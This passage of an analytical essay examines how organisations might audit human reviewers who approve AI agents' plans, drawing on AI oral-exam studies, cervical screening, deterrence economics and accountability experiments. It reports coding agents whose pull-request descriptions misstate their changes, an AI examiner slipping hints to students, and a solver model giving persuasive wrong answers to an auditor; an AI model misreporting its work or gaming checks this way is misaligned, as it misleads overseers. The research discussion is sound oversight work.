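Voice AI makes follow-up questions cheap too. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes final exams for a product-management course at New York University, which 36 students took in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. An AI examiner asked each student about their own project and then about a case from the course. Three models from different companies graded each transcript separately, then read one another's reasoning and revised their grades.

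Grading the first 36 exams cost $10.30, compared with about $750 for two human graders. A $99 monthly subscription covered the speech. An organisation that exceeded its subscription's limit would pay about $3.40 for a 30-minute exam, including grading.

At that price, examining all 2,000 approvals would cost $6,800 a quarter. But the reviewers would spend 1,000 hours answering questions, more than the 590 hours needed for 59 audits by people. If a reviewer's time is worth $100 an hour, each half-hour exam costs another $50. Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest adding a short oral check to every written assignment, at around $1 for ten minutes. A ten-minute check on every approval would still take reviewers 333 hours.

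Following up the failures could take even more time. Suppose the AI examiner catches 80% of reviewers who did not understand the plan and wrongly fails 5% of those who did. If reviewers did not understand 5% of 2,000 plans, the examiner would fail 80 approvals correctly and 95 wrongly. Deep audits of all 175 would take 1,750 hours, about three times as long as the 59 random ones. The organisation could instead ask everyone who fails to reread the plan. That is a mild consequence, so wrongly failing someone would do little harm.

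Someone also has to write the exam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos needed four to eight hours to write the questions and grading rules for a new exam, but a whole class could share them. Every plan is different and would need its own questions, so software would have to write most of them, and someone would have to check that they were good.

Cheating is harder to deal with. The students took the exam at home and had to film themselves, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that they cannot fully prevent a second AI system from feeding a student answers through a headset. A reviewer at work could cheat in similar ways, and may have the agent that wrote the plan open in another window. Supervised rooms would help, but they would remove much of the convenience.

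### How far to trust an AI examiner

Ipeirotis and Rizakos found that their three models agreed well after reading one another's reasoning, with identical scores in 74% of cases in the first group of students and 86% in the second. But as with human auditors, agreement does not show that the grades are right. The instructor's grades for the first group were closest to those of the most lenient model, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter models' lower scores after reading the evidence they cited. This only weakly confirms the lower scores, because the instructor had already seen the models' arguments. Ipeirotis and Rizakos have not yet run a proper test, in which experts would grade the transcripts without seeing the models' scores.

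Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, found one way an AI examiner can be too generous. They ran typed exams at a median cost of $0.27, in which one model talked to the student while a hidden model tracked the grading rules and guided the questions. They first tested the system on 11 simulated students, including bluffers and students who tried to extract the answers. They invented a scientific procedure for these tests because a model playing an ignorant student might give correct answers about a real topic. The system gave every simulated student the expected grade.

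With real students, the AI examiner awarded the top grade in 20 of 40 attempts. Another model gave only 2 top grades after reading the finished transcripts. When Challen and Zilles had the original model reread the transcripts, its grades were much closer to the second model's than to its own earlier ones, so the difference came mainly from grading during the conversation. The examiner appears to have put hints in its follow-up questions and then given students credit for using them. Neither set of grades is certainly right, since Challen and Zilles agreed exactly on only 6 of the 10 transcripts they both graded.

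An examiner can easily make the same mistake when auditing a plan. Asking whether customers would be locked out if the copying stopped halfway tells the reviewer what to worry about. Challen and Zilles plan to grade from the whole transcript after the exam and send cases to a person if the two grades disagree. They also recommend regular audits of real exams, because their simulated students had not revealed the problem.

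An AI examiner may get its idea of the right answer from the agent that wrote the plan. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions of their code sometimes understate how much they changed or list changes they never made. About 1.7% of the descriptions were highly inconsistent with the code. An examiner that relies on an inaccurate description will pass a reviewer who repeats the mistake and may fail one who noticed it. In the exams run by Ipeirotis and Rizakos, the AI examiner had only a summary of each student's project. An examiner with only a summary could not have caught the team lead in the test-harness case, whose wrong answer was discovered only when a colleague looked at the code. If the examiner and the agent use the same model, they may also miss the same mistakes.

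AI examiners are also bad at choosing at random. When Ipeirotis and Rizakos told their examiner to pick one of eight cases, it chose the same one in 6 of the first 7 exams. They fixed this by drawing the case with ordinary code. An organisation should also use ordinary code to draw approvals and to pick which parts of a plan to ask about.

Bodkin and colleagues want people to run the meeting and ask the audit review board to look for signs that auditors rely too much on AI. This seems right for audits with serious consequences. An AI examiner would be more useful for the ten-minute call right after an approval, since it is available immediately and a person can check the recording later.

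### Quick and thorough checks of cervical smears

The closest measured comparison between quick checks of everything and thorough checks of a sample comes from cervical screening. Laboratory staff examine slides for abnormal cells and miss some, so laboratories recheck slides that the first screener called normal. They can rescreen a random 10% at normal speed or look quickly at all of them, which is called rapid review. *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) describes how UK guidance came to favour a 60-second look at every slide called normal. By 1999, 96% of laboratories in England were using rapid review.

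Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, combined 14 studies of rapid review and compared the results with older data on full rescreening. Rapid review found about 180 extra abnormal slides per 100,000, including about 20 with high-grade lesions, the more serious precancerous changes. Fully rescreening a random 10% would find about 38 (4.7 times fewer), including 2 or 3 with high-grade lesions (7.9 times fewer). The studies did not randomly assign laboratories to a method, so differences between laboratories may explain part of this large gap.

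A full rescreen is still the better check of any single slide. Rapid reviewers looked at ten times as many slides as were fully rescreened in the 10% sample and found 4.7 times as many abnormal ones, or just under half as many per slide. They found about 79% as many high-grade lesions per slide. Rapid review finds more in total because the 10% sample leaves nine slides in ten unchecked.

The same arithmetic applies to approvals. If a quick check catches a share u of the approvals given without understanding, it finds more of them than deep audits do whenever u is greater than q × s. With 59 audits out of 2,000 approvals and an audit sensitivity of 0.8, q × s is about 2.4%, so even a poor quiz might catch more.

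Rapid review of every slide takes more time than rescreening a 10% sample. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, American rules limit staff to 12.5 slides an hour. Rescreening 100 of 1,000 slides at that speed takes 8 hours, while a 60-second look at all 1,000 takes nearly 17. Laboratories therefore spend about twice as long to find 4.7 times as many abnormal slides. They also have to deal with false alarms, since only about 9% of the slides that rapid reviewers flagged were abnormal.

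A random sample of deep audits gives a better estimate of the failure rate than a quick check on everything, because a thorough examiner misses less. If 3% of reviewers fail a quick quiz, the true failure rate could be 3%, or it could be 30% with the quiz catching only a tenth of the failures.

But thorough checks can also miss a lot. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, cite a trial in which full rescreening caught only 30% of the missed slides at the mildest grade of abnormality, and none at more serious grades. They report that most American laboratories claimed to find well over 95% of abnormal slides, while the figure in large blinded studies was about 80%. If a laboratory misses 20 of 100 abnormal slides and its rescreen catches 30% of those, it will find 6 and conclude that its first screening caught 80 out of 86, or 93%.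 In the same way, an audit that misses many failures of understanding would overstate how well reviewers understand the plans they approve.

Renshaw and colleagues used a quick check to estimate how many abnormal slides a full screen misses. At a Montreal hospital, staff spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 slides before a colleague, who did not know the result, screened the slide fully. If the quick look flags half of the abnormal slides that the full screen finds, it probably also flags about half of those that the full screen misses, so the laboratory can estimate the total number of misses by doubling the number it has discovered. This method gave an estimate that the full screen caught 85% to 88% of abnormal slides. That estimate is too high if the slides that the full screen misses are also harder than average to spot in a quick look.

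The comparison with approvals is limited because rapid reviewers look at the slide again, whereas a quiz tests the reviewer rather than the plan. A closer equivalent would be a colleague spending a minute on every approved plan. That would take 33 hours a quarter and might catch some dangerous steps, but it would not show whether the first reviewer understood the plan. Pathologists can also diagnose a doubtful slide, while nobody has an equally firm test of understanding. Reviewers can also learn what the check looks for, a problem that does not arise with slides.

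### Combining a quick check with deep audits

*Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening*, a study of 8,466 women in Germany, used both kinds of check. All the women had a smear and a test for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Doctors invited anyone with an abnormal result for a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. They also invited a random 5% of the women who tested negative on both, to find out how much serious disease the two tests had missed.

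An organisation could check approvals in the same way. Suppose reviewers do not understand 100 of the 2,000 plans they approve, and a five-minute quick check catches half of those approvals and wrongly fails 5% of the other 1,900. The check would send 145 plans back to their reviewers, who might need half an hour each to reread the parts they got wrong. If the second reading works, the number of plans that go ahead without adequate understanding falls from 100 to 50. The 59 deep audits alone would have found only two or three of the 100.

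The organisation would then draw its 59 deep audits from the approvals that passed the quick check. If none failed, the sample would support a 5% limit on the failure rate among plans that go ahead without a second reading. The scheme would take about 830 hours: 167 for the quick checks, 73 for rereading and 590 for the audits. That would add 14% to review time, compared with 10% for the audits alone.

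The organisation would also benefit from auditing about 20 of the approvals that failed the quick check, before the reviewers reread the plans. In this example, the audit would find that about 7 of those 20 reviewers had not understood the plan, compared with about 2 out of 59 among those who passed. If the two groups failed the audit at similar rates, the quick check would not be identifying the reviewers who had not understood, and the organisation could drop it.

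The quick check will probably become less effective as reviewers learn what kind of questions to expect. Deep audits would reveal this only slowly, because they find few failures each quarter. The organisation could test the check more directly by asking volunteers to take it after reading only a plan's summary. According to Castanon, at least two Welsh laboratories tested rapid review in a similar way, by mixing known abnormal slides with those staff had to check.

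The quick check could be a spoken explanation instead of a quiz. When approving a plan, the reviewer would spend two minutes recording what it does, which step is hardest to undo and what could go wrong. This would take 67 hours for 2,000 approvals. As with the STOC videos, nobody would have to watch a recording without a reason, but an AI system could look for explanations that do not match the plan. If the lottery picked the approval, the examiner would already have the reviewer's account from that day, so the examiner could take six hours to prepare and would not need the ten-minute call. Some reviewers would read out a summary the agent wrote, and the examiner would have to detect this with follow-up questions.

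## When a possible audit makes careful review worth the effort

Auditing 59 of 2,000 approvals can improve the other 1,941 mainly by making reviewers read more carefully. Some would read carefully anyway, out of conscience or because the result will affect them. The harder case is a reviewer who cares only about saving time.

### The deterrence condition

If a careful review takes three hours and a skim takes one, the extra effort needed to understand the plan, e, is two hours. Let P be the penalty for a failed audit, measured in the hours of extra work the reviewer would accept to avoid it. Assume for now that a careful reader always understands the plan and a skimmer never does.

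The auditors draw the approval with probability q. A skimmer then fails with probability s, the audit sensitivity, so skimming has an expected cost of qsP. A careful reader spends the extra effort and can still fail, with probability α, the false-failure rate, so careful reading costs e + qαP. Careful reading is at least as cheap as skimming when

q(s − α)P ≥ e

With q at 3%, s at 0.8 and α at 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.0225 × P. If careful review takes two extra hours, it is therefore worth the effort only when failing an audit would be at least as bad for the reviewer as losing about 90 hours, which is more than two working weeks.

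The difference s − α measures how much reading the plan improves the reviewer's chances in an audit. If examiners failed careful readers as often as skimmers, no penalty would make reading worthwhile. The table changes one number at a time:

| Change from the example | Smallest P that makes careful reading pay |
|---|---|
| None | 90 hours |
| Auditors draw 10% of approvals | 27 hours |
| Careful reading takes only half an hour longer | 22 hours |
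| Examiners catch 50% of skimmers, not 80% | 148 hours |
| Examiners wrongly fail 20% of careful readers, not 5% | 111 hours |

A conscientious reviewer needs less pressure. If understanding the plan is worth an hour and a half to the reviewer for its own sake, the possible audit has to outweigh only the remaining half hour of effort, and 22 hours is enough.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from other uses of their time. If the offence brings in Y, and the offender has a probability p of a punishment equivalent to losing f, the expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). For someone indifferent to risk, the offence is worth committing when Y is greater than pf. For a reviewer, Y is the two hours saved and pf is qsP. Becker's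 formula has no term for punishing the innocent, so α has to be added.

If deterrence depends only on the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity (pf), a society can save money on police by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more heavily. An organisation could similarly audit 0.3% of approvals and set the penalty for a failure at 900 hours. Becker points out that whether this deters equally well depends on attitudes to risk. Judges commonly believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which in Becker's model implies that offenders enjoy risk. Reviewers who dislike risk would respond more to severity than to certainty.

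But heavy penalties work badly when audits make mistakes. If the 90-hour penalty got reviewers to read all 2,000 plans carefully, the 59 audits would still fail about three reviewers a quarter. Those three would be the only people penalized, even though they had understood their plans. In the hospital model by Blocki and colleagues, a harsh penalty hurts the employer even when nobody is penalized, because a fearful workplace is less productive.

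### A fixed budget deters less as approvals multiply

The chance of detecting a given failure rate depends almost entirely on the number of audits, while deterrence depends on the fraction. An organisation that grows from 2,000 approvals a quarter to 20,000 by hiring more reviewers can still support a 5% limit with 59 clean audits. But each approval is now a tenth as likely to be drawn, so a failure has to cost the reviewer ten times as much:

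| Approvals a quarter | Audit fraction with 59 audits | P needed | Audits that keep P at 90 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.95% | 90 hours | 59 |
| 5,000 | 1.18% | 226 hours | 148 |
| 20,000 | 0.30% | 904 hours | 590 |

A penalty equivalent to 904 hours is more than five months' work, and few employers would impose that for skimming one plan. Keeping P at 90 hours instead would take 5,900 hours of audits. Large organisations therefore lose the saving they get when they only want to detect a problem if they also want to deter it.

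In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If an organisation's approvals grew by the same proportion and it still did only 59 audits, the P it needed would rise from 90 to 256 hours, even if its examiners and reviewers were as good as before.

An organisation that commits to auditing a set fraction of approvals has to reserve examiners' time before it knows how many approvals there will be. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* studies this problem and warns that too large a reserve ties up resources that could be better used elsewhere. The organisation could reserve enough time for a normal quarter and train some reviewers to examine colleagues' plans when approvals surge.

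### When auditors also choose

So far the audit rate has been a fixed number. In practice, auditors also decide whether an audit is worth their effort, based on what they expect to find. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game.

Suppose an audit takes the audit department 10 hours, and the department values catching a rubber-stamped approval at 250 hours. If s is 0.8 and f is the failure rate, an audit is worth 0.8 × 250 × f, or 200f hours, on average, so auditing is worthwhile only if f is above 5%.

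If every reviewer reads carefully, auditors have nothing to catch and stop auditing. Reviewers then have no reason to read carefully, so they skim. Skimming makes audits worthwhile again, and frequent audits make careful reading worthwhile. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. Reviewers skim 5% of plans, which is just enough to make an audit worthwhile. Auditors examine 3% of approvals, which makes a careful reading just worth the two hours it takes when P is 90.

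If the organisation doubled P to 180 hours, every self-interested reviewer would read carefully at an audit rate of 3%. The auditors would then cut back to 1.5%, below which skimming would become attractive again. In the new equilibrium, they would do half as many audits, and reviewers would still skim 5% of plans. To reduce skimming, the organisation would have to change the auditors' incentives instead. If it doubled the value of a catch to 500 hours, f would fall to 2.5%.

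Tsebelis applied this argument to criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) and reached the same result with two more elaborate models in *Penalty and Crime* (1993). *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the paradox as undermining deterrence policy, because the equilibrium crime rate depends on neither the penalty nor the gain from crime.

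In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a current version in which both players are AI models. A "solver" answers a question, perhaps persuasively but wrongly, and an "auditor" decides whether to check the answer. The equilibrium audit rate is the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the difference between its rewards for passing and failing an audit, so a heavier penalty for failing lowers the rate. The share of good answers depends only on the auditor's payoffs. If false alarms reduce the auditor's payoff more, that share falls, because the auditor needs to expect more bad answers before checking is worthwhile.

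They propose adjusting both models' rewards throughout training. They tested this with a small coding model as the solver, which could write a program or abstain, and an auditor that tried to write a test the program would fail. Wrong programs fell to 29% of all responses, compared with 60% under the best alternative. The solver also abstained more often, and on a separate set of problems it solved fewer than a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. They ran each method only once. Human auditors could similarly lose interest once the people they check appear reliable, but the result is not evidence about employees, who do not learn through thousands of small training updates.

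### Committing to a rate

The paradox depends on the two sides choosing at the same time. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that it fails when the policy-maker moves first. Suppose the organisation publicly commits to an audit rate of 3%. Reviewers then face a fixed risk, and a P of slightly more than 90 hours is enough to make all of them read. If the organisation doubles P, it can halve the audit rate and still prevent skimming.

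von Stengel proves a general version of this. In a game of this kind, the inspector does best by committing to the same inspection rate as in the mixed equilibrium. The inspectee is indifferent at that rate but complies, because the inspector could otherwise commit to a very slightly higher one. In the example, the organisation does the same 59 audits a quarter with or without the commitment, but the commitment reduces skimming from 5% of plans to none. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, describe this as the inspector becoming a leader. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that announced inspections can still secure compliance when inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, under what they call reasonable assumptions.

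The promise to audit is hard to keep. If it works, the auditors spend 590 hours a quarter and find only a few false failures, and somebody will propose spending the money elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues want the audit review board to look for a meaningful gap between the number of audits done and the number allowed. A public lottery also lets outsiders check that the auditors examined every approval drawn.

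Neither measure shows whether the examiners tried. If examiners hold every meeting on the list but skip the six hours of preparation and ask easy questions, s falls sharply while the published q stays at 3%.

### Testing the examiner

It is hard to pay someone to look carefully when only they know what they saw. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010 draft; published 2012) gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting no mismatch, Bob will report whichever earns the bonus without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

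In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count to be sure of his wage.

An organisation could also test its examiners by staging some audits with volunteers who either know the plan or bluff. Suppose one volunteer in ten is a bluffer, and measure payments in units of the effort one audit takes. In Rahman's scheme, the examiner would earn 10 units for failing a bluffer and 1.11 for passing a volunteer who knows the plan. Passing everyone without preparing earns an average of 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1 unit per audit, and failing everyone earns 0.1 × 10 = 1. Examining properly earns 2 units, less 1 for the effort, so the examiner does no better than by passing or failing everyone. Slightly higher payments would make the effort worthwhile. Few organisations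 would pay examiners this way, but they could use the results of staged audits to decide who continues as an examiner.

Rahman acknowledges that the scheme fails if the volunteer tells the examiner their role. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) is more pessimistic about adding layers of monitors. He finds that monitoring is impossible without unlimited rewards or punishments if the monitors have no ethical motives and neighbours in the chain can make corrupt deals. Most examiners presumably have some professional pride, but an organisation shouldn't expect a long chain of supervisors to replace it.

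### The rule against punishing individuals

A P of 90 hours conflicts with the scheme Bodkin and colleagues propose. They say that a failure of understanding must not lead to discipline or count against anyone in a performance review, and they want protection against retaliation. They worry about scapegoating and cite Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control.

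Their rule does not reduce P to zero. A reviewer who fails might spend three hours rereading the plan, an hour and a half in a second meeting and 15 hours in meetings about ten earlier approvals, or about 20 hours altogether. Embarrassment may add to that. But with q at 3%, a P of 20 hours deters only skimming that saves less than 27 minutes. If the organisation relied only on these mild consequences, it would have to audit 13% of approvals, or 267 a quarter, to deter a two-hour saving. Those audits would take about 2,670 hours instead of 590.

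Bodkin and colleagues expect the pressure to come from the team instead, because the pause in releases affects every member and an executive becomes responsible for the remedy. Group penalties like this, which economists have long studied, are usually weakened by free-riding. If a pause sets a team of five back by the equivalent of 90 hours, each member's share is 18 hours. For each member to lose 90 hours, the team would have to lose 450.

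Free-riding is worse when one knowledgeable colleague can answer for the whole team. Suppose a reviewer has two teammates who each have an independent 60% chance of knowing the answer to a question. The reviewer's own reading matters only if neither does, which happens 16% of the time. The penalty for failing that question would then have to exceed 550 hours of the reviewer's time to justify the effort. Auditing a single reviewer's approval avoids this problem because nobody else can answer for them.

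Colleagues often know better than auditors which reviewers skim. They can complain, share the work differently or refuse to let a careless reviewer approve their plans. A manager who has lost a release also has a reason to act and, unlike the reviewer, can shorten the queue. But the manager may punish the reviewer when promotions are next decided, without mentioning the audit, so someone outside the team needs to enforce the rule against punishment.

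A costly pause also increases the pressure on examiners from managers who want the release. This pressure can cancel the effect of a larger penalty, because deterrence depends on (s − α)P. If doubling the penalty makes examiners half as likely to fail anyone, s and α both halve and deterrence stays the same. External auditors may depend on the company for income or access, so Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory external audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor. In Rahman's model, group penalties do not work at all if the monitor also bears them and nobody can verify the monitor's report, because the monitor then reports good news without looking.

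### Concealment

Individual penalties give reviewers a reason to hide what they don't know. Suppose a reviewer can cram for three hours between hearing about an audit and attending it, and that this cuts a skimmer's chance of failing from 80% to 40%. With P at 90 hours, cramming reduces the expected penalty by 36 hours, so nearly everyone would do it. A reviewer who skims everything and crams only when selected for audit would average about five minutes of cramming per plan (3% of three hours), compared with two hours for careful reading. The organisation would have to raise P to about 180 hours to make careful reading worthwhile again, which would make cramming even more attractive. Calling the reviewer within an hour of the approval would work better than raising the penalty.

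The blameless rule is partly a defence against cheating. Bodkin and colleagues list it first among their protections, ahead of short notice and the ban on AI help.

Fear can also keep colleagues from reporting a reviewer. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, model an employer who relies on an informant's reports to decide when to investigate. If the employer investigates after every report, the person under suspicion can tell that someone reported them and threaten to retaliate. Random audits may help hide a complaint. A reviewer who already expects about three audits a quarter cannot easily tell whether a fourth was random or prompted by a colleague's complaint, provided the organisation does not act on every complaint.

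### Reviewers who lack time or expertise

The deterrence condition assumed that careful readers always understand the plan. Suppose instead that a reviewer understands it with probability r after a careful reading and k after a skim. The condition becomes

q(s − α)(r − k)P ≥ e

For an expert with r = 0.9 and k = 0.1, P has to be about 110 hours. A reviewer who knows little about databases and is asked to approve a migration might have r = 0.2 and k = 0.1, so P would have to be almost 900 hours. If reading makes no difference to whether the reviewer understands the plan, no penalty can make reading worthwhile, and the reviewer needs training or a different plan to review.

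Lack of time has a similar effect. A reviewer who spends all 520 working hours in a quarter on reviews can give three hours each to at most 173 plans. If 250 arrive and all need a decision, the reviewer can read at most 135 properly and must skim the other 115 in an hour each. A penalty might change which plans they skim, but it can't give them more time. The team-level consequences that Bodkin and colleagues propose suit this case better, because managers decide how many plans each reviewer receives.

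A personal penalty can still help if reviewers are free to refuse. A reviewer who approves a plan they know they do not understand faces an expected penalty of 0.03 × 0.8 × 90, or about two hours. They would do better to pass it to a colleague if the explanation and annoyance would be a smaller burden than that. An organisation could make refusal easy and personally penalise only reviewers who falsely state that they read the whole plan. This would punish dishonesty but not ignorance, although examiners would have to be much surer of their verdict before accusing someone of lying.

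Reviewers can also avoid the audit by rejecting sound plans, because it covers only approvals. If P is large, an anxious reviewer might reject anything complicated. The organisation could guard against this by also asking reviewers to explain a few randomly chosen rejections.

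## Experiments on whether random checks change behaviour

The deterrence condition predicts how a reviewer who cares only about saving time would respond to a possible audit, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests random deep audits on people who approve AI plans. Bodkin and colleagues list the lack of real-world experience as a limitation of their proposal. In the closest experiments, people worked with an automated aid, and some of them expected to be held accountable for the result. Experiments on students, employees, taxpayers and village officials did vary the chance of a check, but their tasks were less like plan review.

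### Accountability and automation bias

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to rely on its messages instead of looking for information themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads people to miss problems because the machine did not report them (omission errors) and to follow the machine's wrong instructions without checking them or despite contrary evidence (commission errors). A reviewer who accepts a flawed plan because the agent recommends it makes a commission error.

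In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people make these errors when experimenters do nothing to make them feel accountable. Eighty students completed simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and some gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

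These students underrated the machine, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They also reported trying as hard as the students without the aid. Self-reported effort is weak evidence, but the errors do not look like a deliberate choice to save time. Relying on the aid helped overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Reviewers are in a similar position if most of the agent's plans are sound.

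In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told different groups of students doing a task of this kind that they would have to justify different parts of their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of automation bias. Accountability for response times or for following the target did not have this effect. An organisation that judges reviewers by how quickly they clear the queue therefore can't expect that pressure to make them check the agent's work.

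The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar traps. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers later compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt more accountable had checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also report less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

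The 1996 result from Mosier and colleagues that Bodkin and colleagues rely on is also about people who felt accountable, so it does not show that an organisation can make people feel that way. Careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever anyone tells them. The pilots may also have had little room to improve, since airline pilots are already responsible for passengers' lives and an interview with a researcher adds little to that. Software reviewers usually have less at stake, so an audit might affect them more.

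*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but not when the experimenters had made them accountable. If the students were split evenly, each combination of aid and accountability had only 13 people. The result suggests that accountability helps most when the machine is often wrong, and a good coding agent is wrong much less often than either aid.

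*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports the experiment most like an oral audit. Forty people played a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions afterwards, and the experimenter told the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared, in their own scores and in the partner's scores. But the combined score of person and partner did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that people who expected an interview worked better with the machine. They also did not rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions.

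Wilkins compared 11 outcomes. If the interview had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one significant difference at the usual 5% level. Three significant differences are less likely to arise by chance, but the three are not independent, because sharing resources affects both players' scores. The comparison also mixes two changes, because one group expected an interview and the other believed nobody would ever look at what it did.

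Wilkins found only two earlier experiments on accountability in people who work with automation, and nobody knew how long the effects last. Most of the experiments are short, but an audit scheme would have to keep reviewers careful for years, mostly on days when no audit takes place.

Older research on accountability between people offers some help with designing the checks. A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which Wilkins summarises, found the largest benefits when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, but did not know who would be listening. People who know a listener's opinions can adopt them. Someone who learns of the interview after deciding may just look for ways to defend the decision. A lottery announced in advance meets the first condition. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to rotate, which would help with the second because reviewers would have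 less chance to learn one examiner's favourite questions.

Reminding people that they are responsible seems to do less. *Check the box!* distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. People often feel less responsible for a task they share, and this can also happen when they share it with a machine. In the experiment, people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those who had read about the system's possible errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not. Adding "you are responsible for this approval" to an approval button would therefore probably have little effect.

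In these experiments, participants who were held accountable expected to have to justify their work. None of the experiments tested a 3% chance of having to do so. The results are therefore better evidence of how reviewers might behave when an audit is certain than when it is unlikely.

### People who check or use AI output

More recent experiments use AI systems that resemble today's, and most vary pay or visibility instead of the chance of an audit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) is particularly relevant because its participants checked whether factual claims in AI output were correct. The researchers offered some of them a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. They tested the bonus on people who had no assistance, people who saw search results and evidence gathered by an AI system, and people who also saw the system's reasoning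 and verdict. The bonus did not increase overall accuracy, with or without assistance.

The bonus for getting at least eight out of ten ratings right was a substantial incentive. Extra effort that raised a participant's accuracy from 70% to 75% would have raised their chance of earning it from 38% to 53%. If participants understood this, their accuracy was probably limited more by their ability to judge, or by the time and evidence they had, than by how hard they tried. The prospect of an audit would not help reviewers with the same limits.

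The form of the incentive also matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) argues that people rely too much on AI advice partly because the usual incentives reward them for it. In the paper's experiment, dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of person and AI, while static incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of performance. Reviewers could similarly learn to produce whatever an audit rewards, such as a fluent two-minute explanation, without understanding the plan any better.

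Two experiments by the economist David Almog show how people can behave when they know someone will see how often they accept a machine's advice. In the first, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog hired 450 freelance workers to sort images into categories. The workers chose a category, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's ratings helped decide which 30% of them would be offered more work at double the pay. In the control group, the evaluator saw only the worker's final accuracy. In another group, the evaluator also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer, and the workers knew this.

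Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched to its advice in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the control group. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds (10%) longer on their first choice, but those choices were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at deciding when to accept the AI's advice. They accepted it less often even though Almog had told them that the evaluator was looking for people who would be accurate in the same AI-assisted task. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their good records did not remove the effect.

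The workers' worries seem to have been justified. Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers, and paid them according to how accurate the worker they were matched with was. They still gave people lower ratings for using the AI, and accepting three more recommendations lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

Money does not explain all of this. In the other experiment, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) recruited 220 people for a similar task and offered a bonus that depended only on accuracy. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won it. Half of them also expected the caller to compare their use of the AI with the average. They used the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, even though nothing else depended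 on the comparison. They were also 55% more likely to say they felt uncomfortable about the call.

In both experiments, the AI's advice was good enough that people did worse by ignoring it, whereas the concern with plans is that reviewers accept too many. The results still suggest that if reviewers believe a high approval rate will count against them, they may reject more plans without getting better at finding the bad ones. The higher rejection rate would look like an improvement, but reviewers would be sending sound plans back to the agent. Auditors should therefore ask about the contents of the plan and ignore how many other plans the reviewer has accepted.

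### Quizzes that depend on chance

Teachers have a version of the reviewer's problem, because they assign reading and can't easily tell who has done it. In *Administering Quizzes at Random to Increase Students' Reading* (2001), Ruscio proposed deciding at random whether a class has a quiz on the day's reading. Students can't safely skip the reading on any day, but the teacher writes and marks fewer quizzes.

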